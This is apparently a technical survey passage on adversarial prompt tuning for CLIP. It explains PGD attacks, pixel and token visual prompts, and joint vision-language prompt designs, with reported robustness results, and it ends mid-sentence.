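# Visual and joint vision-language prompt tuning for the adversarial robustness of CLIP

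## How CLIP is attacked, and where a prompt can be added

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) classifies an image by comparing it with a short written description of each possible class and picking the best match. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained it on 400 million image-text pairs. It needs only the class names to take on a new task, with no further training.

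An attacker can make CLIP misclassify most images by changing each pixel by an amount too small to see. The standard defence, adversarial training, trains the model on such attacked images, which takes a lot of computation and data for a model with about 150 million weights. Adversarial prompt tuning is a lighter form of adversarial training that freezes the weights and adjusts only a small set of extra inputs. These inputs are called a prompt, though they are unrelated to the requests that users type. The prompt can be added to the text that CLIP compares images with, to the image, or to both, and much of the research since 2022 has been about which of these works best.

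### From image and text to a prediction

CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and both output vectors of the same length. In ViT-B/32, the version used in most of the robustness experiments, the image encoder is a transformer that cuts the image into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, which gives 49 patches for an image of the usual size. The encoder turns each patch into a vector and adds one more vector to the sequence, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any part of the image. Twelve transformer layers then update the sequence, each using attention to let every token draw on all the others. The class token's final state becomes the image's feature vector, $\mathbf{z}$.

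The text encoder works on one sentence per class. A template such as "a photo of a {class}" turns the class name into a sentence, the sentence becomes a series of word tokens, and the encoder outputs a feature vector $\mathbf{t}_i$ for class $i$. CLIP then takes the cosine of the angle between $\mathbf{z}$ and each class vector, and a softmax turns these $K$ similarities into probabilities:

$$p(y=i\mid\mathbf{x})=\frac{\exp\left(\cos(\mathbf{z},\mathbf{t}_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\left(\cos(\mathbf{z},\mathbf{t}_j)/\tau\right)}$$

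The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the probabilities react to differences in similarity. Radford and colleagues learned it during training, starting from 0.07, and capped $1/\tau$ at 100. At that limit, if an image has a similarity of 0.30 with "a photo of a cat" and 0.25 with "a photo of a dog", the formula makes the cat about 148 times as probable as the dog ($e^5$). A shift in the image vector just large enough to swap the two similarities reverses these odds.

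The class vectors do not depend on the image, so CLIP can compute them once and reuse them. The text side then amounts to a linear classifier with $K$ fixed directions, and CLIP scores each new image vector against them.

### The attack and its budget

An attacker searches for the altered image $\mathbf{x}'$ that does the most damage within a stated limit:

$$\mathbf{x}'=\arg\max_{\|\mathbf{x}'-\mathbf{x}\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}',y),\qquad \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}',y)=-\log p(y\mid\mathbf{x}')$$

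Here $y$ is the true class, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is high when CLIP gives the true class a low probability. The subscript ∞ means that the limit applies to the largest single change, so the attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. Image files usually store each colour channel in 256 levels, so a budget of 1/255 allows one level up or down, and 4/255 allows four.

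No formula gives this maximum directly. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step many times:

$$\mathbf{x}^{k+1}=\Pi_\epsilon\left(\mathbf{x}^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}^{k},y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it increases the loss. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so every value moves by the same amount $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then pulls back any value that has left the permitted range around the original.

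The common test is PGD-100, which takes 100 such steps. Training uses much shorter attacks, because every step requires a forward and backward pass through the model. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced FAP in *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* and trained against two steps of size 1/255 within a budget of 1/255. When the step is as large as the budget, an attack that starts from the clean image reaches the limit on its first step, and its second can only undo some of the changes. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2024) introduced CAPT in *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning*. They trained with three steps of $2\epsilon/3$ and tested with 100 steps of $\epsilon/4$ from a random starting point.

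These tests are "white-box", meaning that the attacker knows the model's architecture and all its weights. In Zhou and colleagues' test procedure, the attacker also knows the defence, because the attack's gradient is computed through the trained prompts. Robust accuracy is then the share of images that CLIP still classifies correctly under an attack tailored to the defended model. This is a much harder test than an attack prepared against the original model.

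### What the attack does to undefended CLIP

Zhou and colleagues tested undefended ViT-B/32 CLIP with hand-written templates on eleven datasets that are often used in this literature. They attacked it with PGD-100 at a budget of 1/255, the smallest in common use.

| Dataset | Content | Text template | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | general objects | a photo of a {}. | 62.10 | 1.57 |
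| Caltech101 | general objects | a photo of a {}. | 91.50 | 26.23 |
| DTD | textures | {} texture. | 43.70 | 5.07 |
| EuroSAT | satellite images | a centered satellite photo of {}. | 45.20 | 0.03 |
| OxfordPets | breeds of pet | a photo of a {}, a type of pet. | 87.40 | 3.27 |
| FGVCAircraft | aircraft models | a photo of a {}, a type of aircraft. | 19.20 | 0.00 |
| Food101 | dishes | a photo of a {}, a type of food. | 80.50 | 5.03 |
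| Flowers102 | flower species | a photo of a {}, a type of flower. | 66.90 | 1.73 |
| StanfordCars | car models | a photo of a {}. | 60.40 | 0.30 |
| SUN397 | scenes | a photo of a {}. | 62.10 | 1.20 |
| UCF101 | human actions | a photo of a person doing {}. | 62.00 | 2.47 |
| Average | | | 61.91 | 4.26 |

The average slightly overstates CLIP's robustness, because Caltech101 accounts for more than half of it. Over the other ten datasets, robust accuracy is about 2%. On EuroSAT, which has ten classes, random guessing would be right about 10% of the time, but CLIP under attack is right only 0.03% of the time. The perturbation therefore moves the image's features quite reliably into the region of a wrong class, rather than just blurring them.

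Later papers report similar results. *TAME* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which uses budgets from 1/255 to 4/255, reports that the same model's accuracy under PGD is 1.3% on ImageNet and 3.6% on average. Under AutoAttack, a stronger battery of attacks, its average accuracy is zero. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that undefended CLIP classifies 59.69% of clean ImageNet images correctly, and 1.15% of attacked ones.

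### Training against the attack with frozen weights

Adversarial training turns the attack into training material. When the prompt $P$ is the only thing that may change, the problem reads:

$$\min_{P}\;\mathbb{E}_{(\mathbf{x},y)}\left[\max_{\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta},y;\,P,\theta_I,\theta_T)\right]$$

The loss depends on the weights of the image and text encoders, $\theta_I$ and $\theta_T$, but the minimization leaves them fixed. For each batch of images, the procedure runs a short PGD attack against the model with its current prompt, computes the loss on the attacked images and updates the prompt with one gradient descent step. The attack on the next batch uses the updated prompt. The simplest loss for the outer step is the cross-entropy on attacked images, known in this field as the TeCoA loss.

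Adversarial fine-tuning solves the same min-max problem but updates the image encoder's weights. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still divides the defences into those that fine-tune the encoders and those that learn text or visual prompts for frozen encoders.

Training still takes a lot of computation when the weights are frozen, because the gradient must be computed through the encoders for every attack step and again to update the prompt. Zhou and colleagues report a training time of 49.9 days on a single graphics card for a purely visual prompt on all of ImageNet, although that prompt had only 0.24 million parameters. A smaller visual prompt, trained on 16 images per class, took 0.65 days. It used 80 times fewer images and took roughly 77 times less time, so the time saving comes mostly from needing less data.

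### Where a prompt can enter

The outermost place to add a prompt is the image itself. A pixel prompt is a learned pattern that the defender adds to the image or places around it as a border. The defender usually uses the same pattern for every image.

The defender can also insert learned vectors, called prompt tokens, after the encoder has turned the patches into vectors. The sequence then consists of the class token, the prompt tokens and the patch vectors, and the prompt tokens influence how the encoder processes the rest of the sequence through attention.

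A prompt can also be added on the text side, among the word tokens. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) describes the standard version, in which a sequence of learned vectors replaces the hand-written "a photo of a" and the class name follows unchanged. These vectors need not match any real word, so training can adjust them by arbitrarily small amounts.

Token prompts can also be deep, with learned tokens inserted at several layers. A token inserted only at the input changes as it passes through the layers. In Yang and colleagues' design, each of the first nine layers has its own learned tokens. At layers two to nine, these replace the prompt's output from the previous layer. The ninth set then passes through the remaining layers.

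In the baselines of Zhou and colleagues, the visual prompt has five tokens plus a border 30 pixels wide, and the text prompt has 16 tokens. The designs that prompt both encoders use only two tokens per encoder, but in each of the first nine layers. Wang and colleagues call these prompts "V-L Joint" when a learned projection computes one encoder's tokens from the other's, and "V-L Independent" when training adjusts the two sets separately. In broader usage, both kinds are joint prompts, and the kind with the projection is a coupled prompt.

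How much a prompt can achieve depends heavily on where it is added. A text prompt changes only the class vectors $\mathbf{t}_i$. The frozen image encoder maps all the altered versions of a cat picture that the budget allows to a region of feature space, and the attacker can pick any point in that region. A text prompt does not change the region. It can only move the borders between classes to try to make fewer such regions cross a border. If the encoder is so sensitive that the region for a typical cat picture also covers the features of dog and fox pictures, no choice of class vectors will help much.

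A prompt in the pixels or among the image tokens changes the function that the image encoder computes. It therefore changes the region of image vectors that an attacker can reach, and training can try to shrink that region. But the prompt also moves the vectors of clean images, which can make CLIP less accurate because it relies on the match between those vectors and the text. A visual prompt adds some computation for every image, whereas the class vectors from a text prompt can be computed once and stored.

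Early papers disagreed about whether text prompts alone are enough. Li, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, found that the success of both attack and defence depends on the wording of the text prompt, so they trained that wording and left the image side unchanged. Yang and colleagues objected that attacked images have features distributed quite differently from clean ones, so prompts in the text encoder alone cannot restore the match between image and text. The geometry supports this objection, but how strongly depends on the image encoder.

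### Few-shot, base-to-new and cross-dataset tests

Experimenters test trained prompts in three settings, and the same method can look good in one and mediocre in another.

The few-shot setting measures how well a prompt adapts to a known task. The prompt is trained on a handful of images per class and tested on images of the same classes. Zhou and colleagues use 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 images per class. Yang and colleagues use 1, 4 or 16 images per class, or the full training set, except on ImageNet, where they use 100 images per class in place of the full set.

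The base-to-new test splits a dataset's classes into two halves, base and new. The prompt is trained on 16 images per base class, then tested on both halves. For the new half, the text encoder receives class names not used in training, so a prompt that has only fitted the base classes fails. Each half has half as many classes to choose from, so its accuracy can't be compared with accuracy on the whole dataset.

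In the cross-dataset test, the prompt is trained on ImageNet and then applied unchanged to the other ten datasets. This test most closely resembles how people use CLIP, on tasks that nobody had in mind during training. The training set has 16 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, or 1.25% of the full dataset.

### Plain CLIP and backbones that are already robust

Papers differ in their backbone, the frozen model to which the prompt is added. Zhou and colleagues start from the CLIP that OpenAI released. Yang and colleagues, following the set-up of Li and colleagues, start from an image encoder already adversarially fine-tuned with TeCoA, a method Chengzhi Mao and colleagues published in 2022. Both backbones use the ViT-B/32 architecture, so the difference is easy to miss.

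The starting backbone has a very large effect on robust accuracy. With hand-written text and no learned prompt, Yang and colleagues' backbone scores 38.49% on ImageNet images attacked at 1/255, where plain CLIP scores 1.57%. Its clean accuracy is 55.16%. At 4/255, they report 10.28% robust and 39.63% clean accuracy. Clean accuracy involves no attack and should not vary with the budget, so the two sets of results must come from different backbones, presumably one for each budget. A prompt-tuning method that reports 39% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 1/255 has therefore gained about 37 points if it started from plain CLIP, but only about half a point if it started from Yang and colleagues' 1/255 backbone.

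Robust backbones also differ in how they are trained. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), the original TeCoA recipe was ten epochs of training against a two-step attack at 1/255, and later work got better results from two epochs against a ten-step attack. That later work, *Robust CLIP* (2024), also introduced FARE, which needs no labels. FARE trains the encoder to give an attacked image the same vector that the original CLIP gives the clean image. At 1/255, it kept clean accuracy on new tasks close to the original CLIP's but was slightly less robust than TeCoA. In *Double Visual Defense* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model from scratch on attacked images, using web-scale data, instead of fine-tuning an existing model. They claim about 20% more robustness on ImageNet than the best earlier models.

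The backbone matters to the dispute over text prompts. Adversarial fine-tuning shrinks the regions that an attacker can reach, so redrawing the borders between classes may well help a fine-tuned encoder. Li and colleagues' text-only results come from such an encoder, so they do not show that a text prompt could protect plain CLIP. The backbone also changes what "few-shot" means. A 16-shot prompt on a TeCoA encoder is trained on 16 images per class, but the encoder was already trained on attacked versions of the whole of ImageNet.

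## Prompts in the image alone: learned pixels and learned tokens

Hyojin Bahng and colleagues proposed pixel prompts in 2022 as an efficient way to adapt a frozen model to a new task. Later that year, Chen, Lorenz and colleagues tested them as a defence in *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness*. They used a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, rather than CLIP. It had been given standard training on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. Their budget was 8/255, eight times the smallest budget commonly used with CLIP.

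### One pattern for every image

Chen and colleagues first looked for a single pattern $P$ that would keep the frozen model accurate on clean and attacked images alike:

$$\min_{P}\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}+P,y)\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\mathbf{x}'-\mathbf{x}\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}'+P,y)\right]$$

The first term is the loss on clean images, and the second is the loss on attacked ones. They set $\lambda$ to 1, which weights the two equally. The table gives their results for this pattern and for the class-wise prompts they tried next.

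| Prompt on ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust, 10 PGD steps (%) | Robust, 100 PGD steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.92 | 0 | 0 |
| One pattern, clean training only | 94.48 | 0 | 0 |
| One pattern, adversarial training | 27.75 | 16.90 | 16.70 |
| One pattern per class, trained separately | 19.69 | 13.91 | 13.58 |
| One pattern per class, trained together (C-AVP) | 57.57 | 34.75 | 33.63 |

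The single adversarially trained pattern lowers clean accuracy by 67 points. Under attack, the model is about 7 points more accurate than random guessing, which would be right 10% of the time.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to a lack of capacity: a pattern that is the same for every image cannot learn enough to counter perturbations computed for each image separately. A linear classifier shows the problem in its purest form. If the score of class $i$ is $\mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}+b_i$, then with the prompt in place the true class $y$ leads class $j$ by

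$$(\mathbf{w}_y-\mathbf{w}_j)\cdot\mathbf{x}+(\mathbf{w}_y-\mathbf{w}_j)\cdot P+b_y-b_j$$

and the attacker can cut this lead by up to $\epsilon\|\mathbf{w}_y-\mathbf{w}_j\|_1$. The prompt contributes a constant that doesn't depend on the image, and it has no effect on how much the attacker can take away. It only shifts the balance between classes, so whatever it adds to the lead of cats over dogs, it subtracts from the lead of dogs over cats.

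Because a deep network is nonlinear, a learned pattern can also change how strongly the network reacts to other changes in the pixels. But the same pattern must do this for every image, whereas the attacker tailors each perturbation to a single image.

### A prompt for each class

The obvious way to add capacity is to train several patterns. Chen and colleagues gave each class $i$ its own prompt $P_i$, trained on images of that class. The class of a test image is unknown, so the prompts also have to decide it:

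$$\hat{y}=\arg\max_{i}\,f_i(\mathbf{x}+P_i)$$

Here $f_i$ is the model's confidence in class $i$. The model processes ten copies of the image, each with a different prompt, and for each copy keeps only its confidence in that prompt's class. It predicts the class with the highest of these ten confidences.

Training a separate prompt for each class did worse than using a single pattern. Each prompt was trained only on images from its own class, so the easiest way to lower the loss is to learn a pattern that pushes any image towards that class. This is much like a backdoor trigger, a pattern that an attacker plants to force a chosen output. At test time, ten such patterns each push every image towards a different class.

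C-AVP (class-wise adversarial visual prompting) trains the ten prompts together and adds three penalties to the loss. For an image whose true class is $y$, they are:

$$\ell_1=\max\Big\{\max_{k\ne y}f_k(\mathbf{x}+P_k)-f_y(\mathbf{x}+P_y),\,-\tau\Big\}$$

$$\ell_2=\max\Big\{f_i(\mathbf{x}+P_i)-f_y(\mathbf{x}+P_i),\,-\tau\Big\}\quad\text{for } i\ne y$$

$$\ell_3=\max\Big\{\max_{k\ne y}f_y(\mathbf{x}+P_k)-f_y(\mathbf{x}+P_y),\,-\tau\Big\}$$

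The penalty $\ell_1$ trains the selection rule directly, since it is low when the true class wins the comparison between prompts. The penalty $\ell_2$ counters the backdoor effect by training the model to favour "dog" even when an image of a dog carries the cat prompt. The penalty $\ell_3$ trains the model to be more confident in the true class under the matching prompt than under any other. Each penalty stops falling once the value that should be larger leads by the threshold $\tau$, which is set to 0.1.

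Most of the improvement comes from $\ell_2$, which alone raised clean accuracy from 19.69% to 40.01% and robust accuracy from 13.91% to 25.40%. Adding $\ell_1$ raised them to 57.03% and 32.39%. The third penalty added little to these two, and using it alone made the results slightly worse.

C-AVP doubles both the clean and the robust accuracy of the single pattern, but the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack is almost the same, at 61% for the single pattern and 60% for C-AVP. The class-wise prompts are more robust because they classify more clean images correctly. This is consistent with the penalties, which all use clean images.

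C-AVP's main advantage is speed. It takes 1.4 times as long per image as the bare model, while the three other test-time defences in the comparison take between 59 and 518 times as long. However, two of the three were more robust. The fastest of the three had 50.6% robust accuracy with about the same clean accuracy as C-AVP, and another had 40.3% robust accuracy with 91.1% clean accuracy. The paper doesn't make clear whether the test attack's gradient passed through the prompts, which can matter a great deal for a defence of this kind.

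Class-wise prompts are a poor fit for CLIP. On ImageNet, the model would have to process a thousand copies of every image, and a class not in the training data would have no prompt.

### What a prompt inherits from a robust model

Robustness is easier to achieve with a pixel prompt if the frozen model is already robust. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Visual Prompting*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) tested how much of a model's robustness remains when a prompt adapts it to a new dataset. They trained pixel prompts for one ordinary ImageNet classifier and three adversarially trained ones, using unattacked images of flower species, textures and house numbers. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 fixed outputs, so they also needed a label mapping, which assigns each new class to one of those outputs.

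The prompts on the ordinary classifier had no robustness. Those on the robust classifiers were much more robust but had lower clean accuracy, and they inherited both traits from their source models. A better source model did not reliably give a better prompt. The attack was FGSM, which takes a single gradient step and is much weaker than PGD, so these results are a generous estimate of the robustness the prompts inherit.

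The prompts also looked different, resembling random noise on the ordinary classifier but containing recognisable shapes on the robust ones. Qi Li and colleagues attribute this to the gradient of the loss with respect to the prompt's pixels, which training uses to update the prompt. In robust models, this gradient tends to highlight features that people also notice.

Prompt Boundary Loose (PBL) is designed to recover some clean accuracy. It divides the classifier's outputs into blocks, keeps only the highest value in each block, and maps the new classes to the blocks. This gives each new class a larger decision region without changing the frozen model. With a robust ResNet-18 on the texture dataset DTD, PBL raised clean accuracy from 4.02% to 5.56% and adversarial accuracy from 26.47% to 39.36%.

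An adversarial accuracy above the clean accuracy makes sense only if the two percentages have different bases. Presumably the adversarial figure is the share of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly under attack. If so, the prompted model classified about 1% of all attacked images correctly before PBL and about 2% after it, roughly the rate of guessing among DTD's 47 classes. The prompts preserve robustness in a relative sense, but the prompted model is too inaccurate to use as a classifier.

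CLIP avoids part of this problem. It needs no label mapping, because the defender can simply write the names of the new classes.

### Pixel prompts on a robust CLIP

Yang and colleagues used a pixel prompt, which they called AVP, as one of the baselines for CAPT. It was presumably one pattern for all images, since ImageNet has so many classes. They trained it on CLIP backbones already made robust with TeCoA. The next table compares AVP, trained on 16 images per class, with the same backbone using only hand-written text.

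| Dataset | Budget | Clean, text only (%) | Clean, with pixel prompt (%) | Robust, text only (%) | Robust, with pixel prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1/255 | 55.16 | 55.25 | 38.49 | 38.77 |
| Caltech101 | 1/255 | 83.94 | 83.81 | 74.00 | 74.73 |
| OxfordPets | 1/255 | 74.87 | 74.76 | 58.63 | 58.27 |
| StanfordCars | 1/255 | 25.31 | 30.99 | 12.30 | 18.67 |
| Food101 | 1/255 | 44.99 | 43.98 | 26.25 | 27.34 |
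| FGVCAircraft | 1/255 | 12.48 | 14.61 | 5.88 | 9.48 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 39.63 | 39.61 | 10.28 | 11.18 |
| Caltech101 | 4/255 | 77.44 | 77.36 | 42.76 | 44.67 |
| OxfordPets | 4/255 | 61.49 | 61.00 | 14.34 | 15.24 |
| StanfordCars | 4/255 | 10.33 | 11.51 | 0.92 | 1.52 |
| Food101 | 4/255 | 21.70 | 20.69 | 3.19 | 3.50 |
| FGVCAircraft | 4/255 | 7.02 | 7.71 | 0.48 | 1.05 |

The prompt usually helps only slightly here, though it does little harm, unlike the single pattern on CIFAR-10. Across the six datasets, it adds an average of about 2 points of robust accuracy at 1/255 and 0.9 points at 4/255. On ImageNet, the backbone had already been adversarially trained on the same classes, so the prompt may have had little left to learn.

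StanfordCars and FGVCAircraft at 1/255 are the exceptions. On StanfordCars, clean accuracy rose by 5.7 points and robust accuracy by 6.4. The share of correct answers that stayed correct under attack also rose, from 49% to 60% on StanfordCars and from 47% to 65% on FGVCAircraft. The pattern therefore made CLIP more robust as well as adapting it to pictures of cars and aircraft. At 4/255 both gains shrink to less than a point, and the starting values are so low that the model is useless under attack with or without the prompt.

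More training data seldom improves robust accuracy by much. On ImageNet at 1/255, robust accuracy was 38.66% with one image per class and 38.85% with a hundred. On StanfordCars it rose from 12.49% with one image to 18.67% with sixteen, but the full training set added only another 0.6 points. Food101 gained more from the full training set, which brought robust accuracy to 32.24%, against 27.34% with sixteen images. On most datasets, then, robustness seems to be limited by what one pattern can do, as Chen and colleagues argued.

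The small gain on ImageNet carries over to other images of the same classes. With a prompt trained at 4/255, robust accuracy rose from 7.49% to 8.12% on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, and from 7.21% to 7.69% on sketches. Clean accuracy hardly changed on either.

### Tokens trained against fixed class texts

Prompt tokens act inside the image encoder. In *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022) trained visual prompts with TeCoA, the same text-guided loss they used for fine-tuning. Papers on adversarial prompts call this method AdvVP. Its tokens go between the class token and the patches, whereas in *TAPT* (2024), which tunes prompts at test time, they come after the patches. The order makes no difference in this encoder, because a patch's position is represented only by a position code added to its vector.

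In each layer, every token takes in a weighted average of information from all the tokens. The weights add up to one, so any weight on the prompt tokens reduces the weight on the patches. This can dampen the effect of an attack on the patches, but it also dampens the real content of the image. Training has to find prompt tokens that dampen the attack more than the content.

The class texts stay fixed, so the class vectors $\mathbf{t}_i$ do not change during training. This helps with new tasks, because the vectors of classes absent from the training data also stay where CLIP's original training put them. Zhou and colleagues see a drawback in hand-written descriptions, which cover only the content of an image and not what an attack does to its features.

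AdvVP learns pixels as well as tokens. For training on all of ImageNet, its prompt had 200 tokens and a border 40 pixels wide. In ViT-B/32, where each token is a vector of 768 numbers, the 200 tokens hold 153,600 values. The border holds another 88,320 within an image of 224 by 224 pixels and three colours. The tokens also lengthen the sequence from 50 to 250, which slows every later use of the encoder.

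In the smaller version that Zhou and colleagues used for their few-shot tests, the five tokens hold 3,840 values and the 30-pixel border holds 69,840, so pixels make up about 95% of the prompt. Poor few-shot results for AdvVP are therefore at least as much evidence against pixel prompts as against token prompts.

*Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) used a third version, with 100 tokens and a pattern that covers the entire image. "AdvVP" therefore refers to prompts of very different sizes, and a comparison between papers has to account for this.

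Mao and colleagues compared visual prompting with fine-tuning the image encoder. Prompting was more effective when the loss had no text guidance, but fine-tuning was more effective when it did. A plausible reason is that a loss that ignores the class texts lets the image vectors drift away from them, and fine-tuning, which can change every weight, allows more drift than a prompt does. Once the loss ties the image vectors to the texts, this greater freedom becomes an advantage.

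They report an average gain of more than 31 points in robust accuracy over the original CLIP, across ImageNet and 15 other datasets. That figure covers their approach as a whole and should not be attributed to prompting, since the text-guided loss worked better with fine-tuning than with prompting.

### Runs that never start learning

With few training images, AdvVP often fails completely. Zhou and colleagues trained it on plain CLIP with three random seeds per dataset. The table shows the mean and standard deviation at 16 images per class and a budget of 1/255, next to the accuracy of random guessing.

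| Dataset | Guessing (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 0.1 | 46.27 ± 1.46 | 12.77 ± 1.46 |
| Caltech101 | 1.0 | 90.40 ± 0.42 | 52.60 ± 1.14 |
| DTD | 2.1 | 29.20 ± 9.73 | 13.87 ± 4.00 |
| EuroSAT | 10.0 | 18.13 ± 5.96 | 15.83 ± 4.65 |
| OxfordPets | 2.7 | 56.40 ± 38.18 | 16.43 ± 11.55 |
| FGVCAircraft | 1.0 | 1.33 ± 0.24 | 0.63 ± 0.39 |
| Food101 | 1.0 | 1.07 ± 0.09 | 0.80 ± 0.28 |
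| Flowers102 | 1.0 | 56.17 ± 0.61 | 22.03 ± 0.45 |
| StanfordCars | 0.5 | 14.83 ± 20.34 | 3.57 ± 4.69 |
| SUN397 | 0.3 | 54.70 ± 0.64 | 17.63 ± 0.69 |
| UCF101 | 1.0 | 0.97 ± 0.21 | 0.93 ± 0.21 |

On Food101, FGVCAircraft and UCF101, all three runs ended with accuracy close to chance, even on clean images. The standard deviations in these rows are small because every run failed in the same way.

The large standard deviations come from some runs succeeding and others failing. On OxfordPets, a mean of 56.40% and a standard deviation of 38.18 points over three runs fit two runs at about 83% and one at about 2%, if the population formula was used. The figures for one, four and eight images per class are almost the same, so one run in three seems to have failed each time. On StanfordCars, the same calculation gives one run at about 44% and two below 1%.

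On OxfordPets, undefended CLIP classifies 3.27% of attacked images correctly, while the two successful runs must have averaged around 25%, with clean accuracy about four points lower. The averages therefore understate what an image-only prompt can do and don't show how often it does nothing.

A failed run can look like a success when robust accuracy is reported without clean accuracy and the accuracy expected from guessing. On EuroSAT with eight images per class, AdvVP had a clean accuracy of 9.87% and a robust accuracy of 9.77%, both about what guessing would give. Undefended CLIP scores 0.03% under the same attack, so the prompt appears to add almost ten points of robustness. But a model that gives the same answer for every image is immune to attack and still useless as a classifier.

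More images per class did not prevent the failures. Accuracy on UCF101 was near chance with one, two, four and sixteen images per class, and with eight, one of the three runs appears to have worked. On Flowers102, where no runs failed, robust accuracy fell from 29.70% with one image per class to 22.03% with sixteen.

Zhou and colleagues examined one such failure, on DTD with eight images per class and the TeCoA loss, by comparing two runs with the same settings. The loss kept falling throughout one run but levelled off soon after the start of the other. They suspected that in the failed run the model could not yet classify the clean versions of the sampled images well enough. The TeCoA loss uses only attacked images, so the prompt would have had to learn the task and resistance to the attack at the same time, from just a few of them.

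To test this, they first tuned the prompt on clean versions of the training images from the failed run. Adversarial training then worked, and both clean and robust accuracy rose considerably. A loss with separate clean and adversarial terms also avoided the failure, in a single stage of training. C-AVP, which used a different model, also gained its robustness mainly from penalties that helped it classify clean images.

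The repair is good evidence that the order of learning matters, but it rests on one dataset. Zhou and colleagues also connect the failure with AdvMaPLe, which has prompts in both encoders, rather than with AdvVP. The two methods share a loss, so the explanation may well apply to both. Adding clean images is not enough by itself. In another of their experiments with prompts in both encoders, adding a clean cross-entropy term to the TeCoA loss lowered clean accuracy on the training classes from 57.96% to 48.18% and robust accuracy from 30.10% to 26.57%. The two-term loss that worked replaced the TeCoA term with a term that compares predictions for clean and attacked images.

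AdvVP's own failures do not closely follow CLIP's clean accuracy either. Before any training, CLIP classifies 80.50% of Food101 images correctly, yet all three runs at 16 images per class collapsed there. On Flowers102, it classifies only 66.90% correctly, yet every run worked. If poor clean accuracy causes the failures, it must be the accuracy of CLIP with the prompt in place, which a bad early update can ruin.

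The learning rate makes such an update quite possible. Zhou and colleagues kept the rate of 40 from the original AdvVP recipe but trained the designs with prompts in both encoders at 0.0035. They do not report trying a lower rate for AdvVP, so its few-shot failures may be partly due to a learning rate chosen for far more data. When trained on all of ImageNet, which took much more computation, the larger AdvVP prompt reached an average robust accuracy of 25.21% on other datasets, about twice that of the 16-image version.

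## Prompting both encoders: independent and coupled designs

AdvVP adapts only the image side because its class texts never change. A joint prompt lets training move the image and class vectors together. Khattak, Rasheed and colleagues (2022), in *MaPLe*, proposed the design that most adversarial versions copy. They wanted higher accuracy on clean images and argued that prompting one encoder adapts only part of a model whose predictions depend on both. Zhou and colleagues trained two forms of the design, AdvVLP and AdvMaPLe, on attacked images, and then modified the design to make FAP. Other groups use other names for the approach, such as "Multi-modal Adversarial Prompt Tuning" by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *NAP-Tuning*.

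### Two tokens in each of nine layers

AdvVLP, AdvMaPLe and FAP all use deep prompts, with two new tokens per encoder in each of the first nine layers. Let $\mathbf{c}_i$ be the class token after layer $i$ of the image encoder, $E_i$ the patch vectors, and $P^v_i$ the two tokens learned for layer $i$. Then

$$[\mathbf{c}_i,\,E_i,\,\_\,]=I_i\left([\mathbf{c}_{i-1},\,E_{i-1},\,P^v_i]\right),\qquad i=1,\dots,9$$

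The blank stands for the layer's output at the two prompt positions, which the model discards and replaces with the next pair of prompts. The prompts still affect the class token and the patches, which attend to them within that layer.

Training therefore learns 18 image tokens, but the sequence grows by only two, from 50 to 52.

The text encoder works the same way, with two learned tokens $P^t_i$ per layer next to the word tokens. MaPLe initializes the first pair with the embeddings of "a photo", keeps the words "of a" fixed, and initializes the deeper pairs randomly. Random initialization in every layer gave almost the same accuracy.

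### Separate tokens or a projection

AdvVLP learns the image tokens and the text tokens separately, so the two sets affect each other only through the loss. In ViT-B/32, each image token has 768 parameters and each text token has 512, and the whole prompt has 23,040. CAPT, the method of Yang and colleagues, also uses independent deep prompts.

AdvMaPLe learns only the text tokens freely. It computes the image tokens from them with a learned linear projection $F$:

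$$P^v_i=F_i(P^t_i)$$

The projection has about 394,000 parameters, far more than the tokens. Khattak and colleagues gave each layer its own projection, which brought MaPLe to 3.55 million parameters, or 2.85% of CLIP's size. They also tried a version with one projection for all layers, which had 0.41 million. Zhou and colleagues report 0.42 million parameters for FAP, which is consistent with a single shared projection.

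Coupling sounds like a restriction, but it rules out practically no combination of prompts. Each encoder has only 18 learned tokens, and a linear map can send 18 linearly independent vectors to any 18 targets. What coupling changes is the path that training takes. Take a single text token $\mathbf{p}_t$ and its image token $\mathbf{p}_v=F\mathbf{p}_t$, and let $\mathbf{g}_t$ and $\mathbf{g}_v$ be the gradients of the loss with respect to each. With independent tokens, a small training step of size $\eta$ changes the image token by $-\eta\,\mathbf{g}_v$. With coupled tokens, the change is approximately

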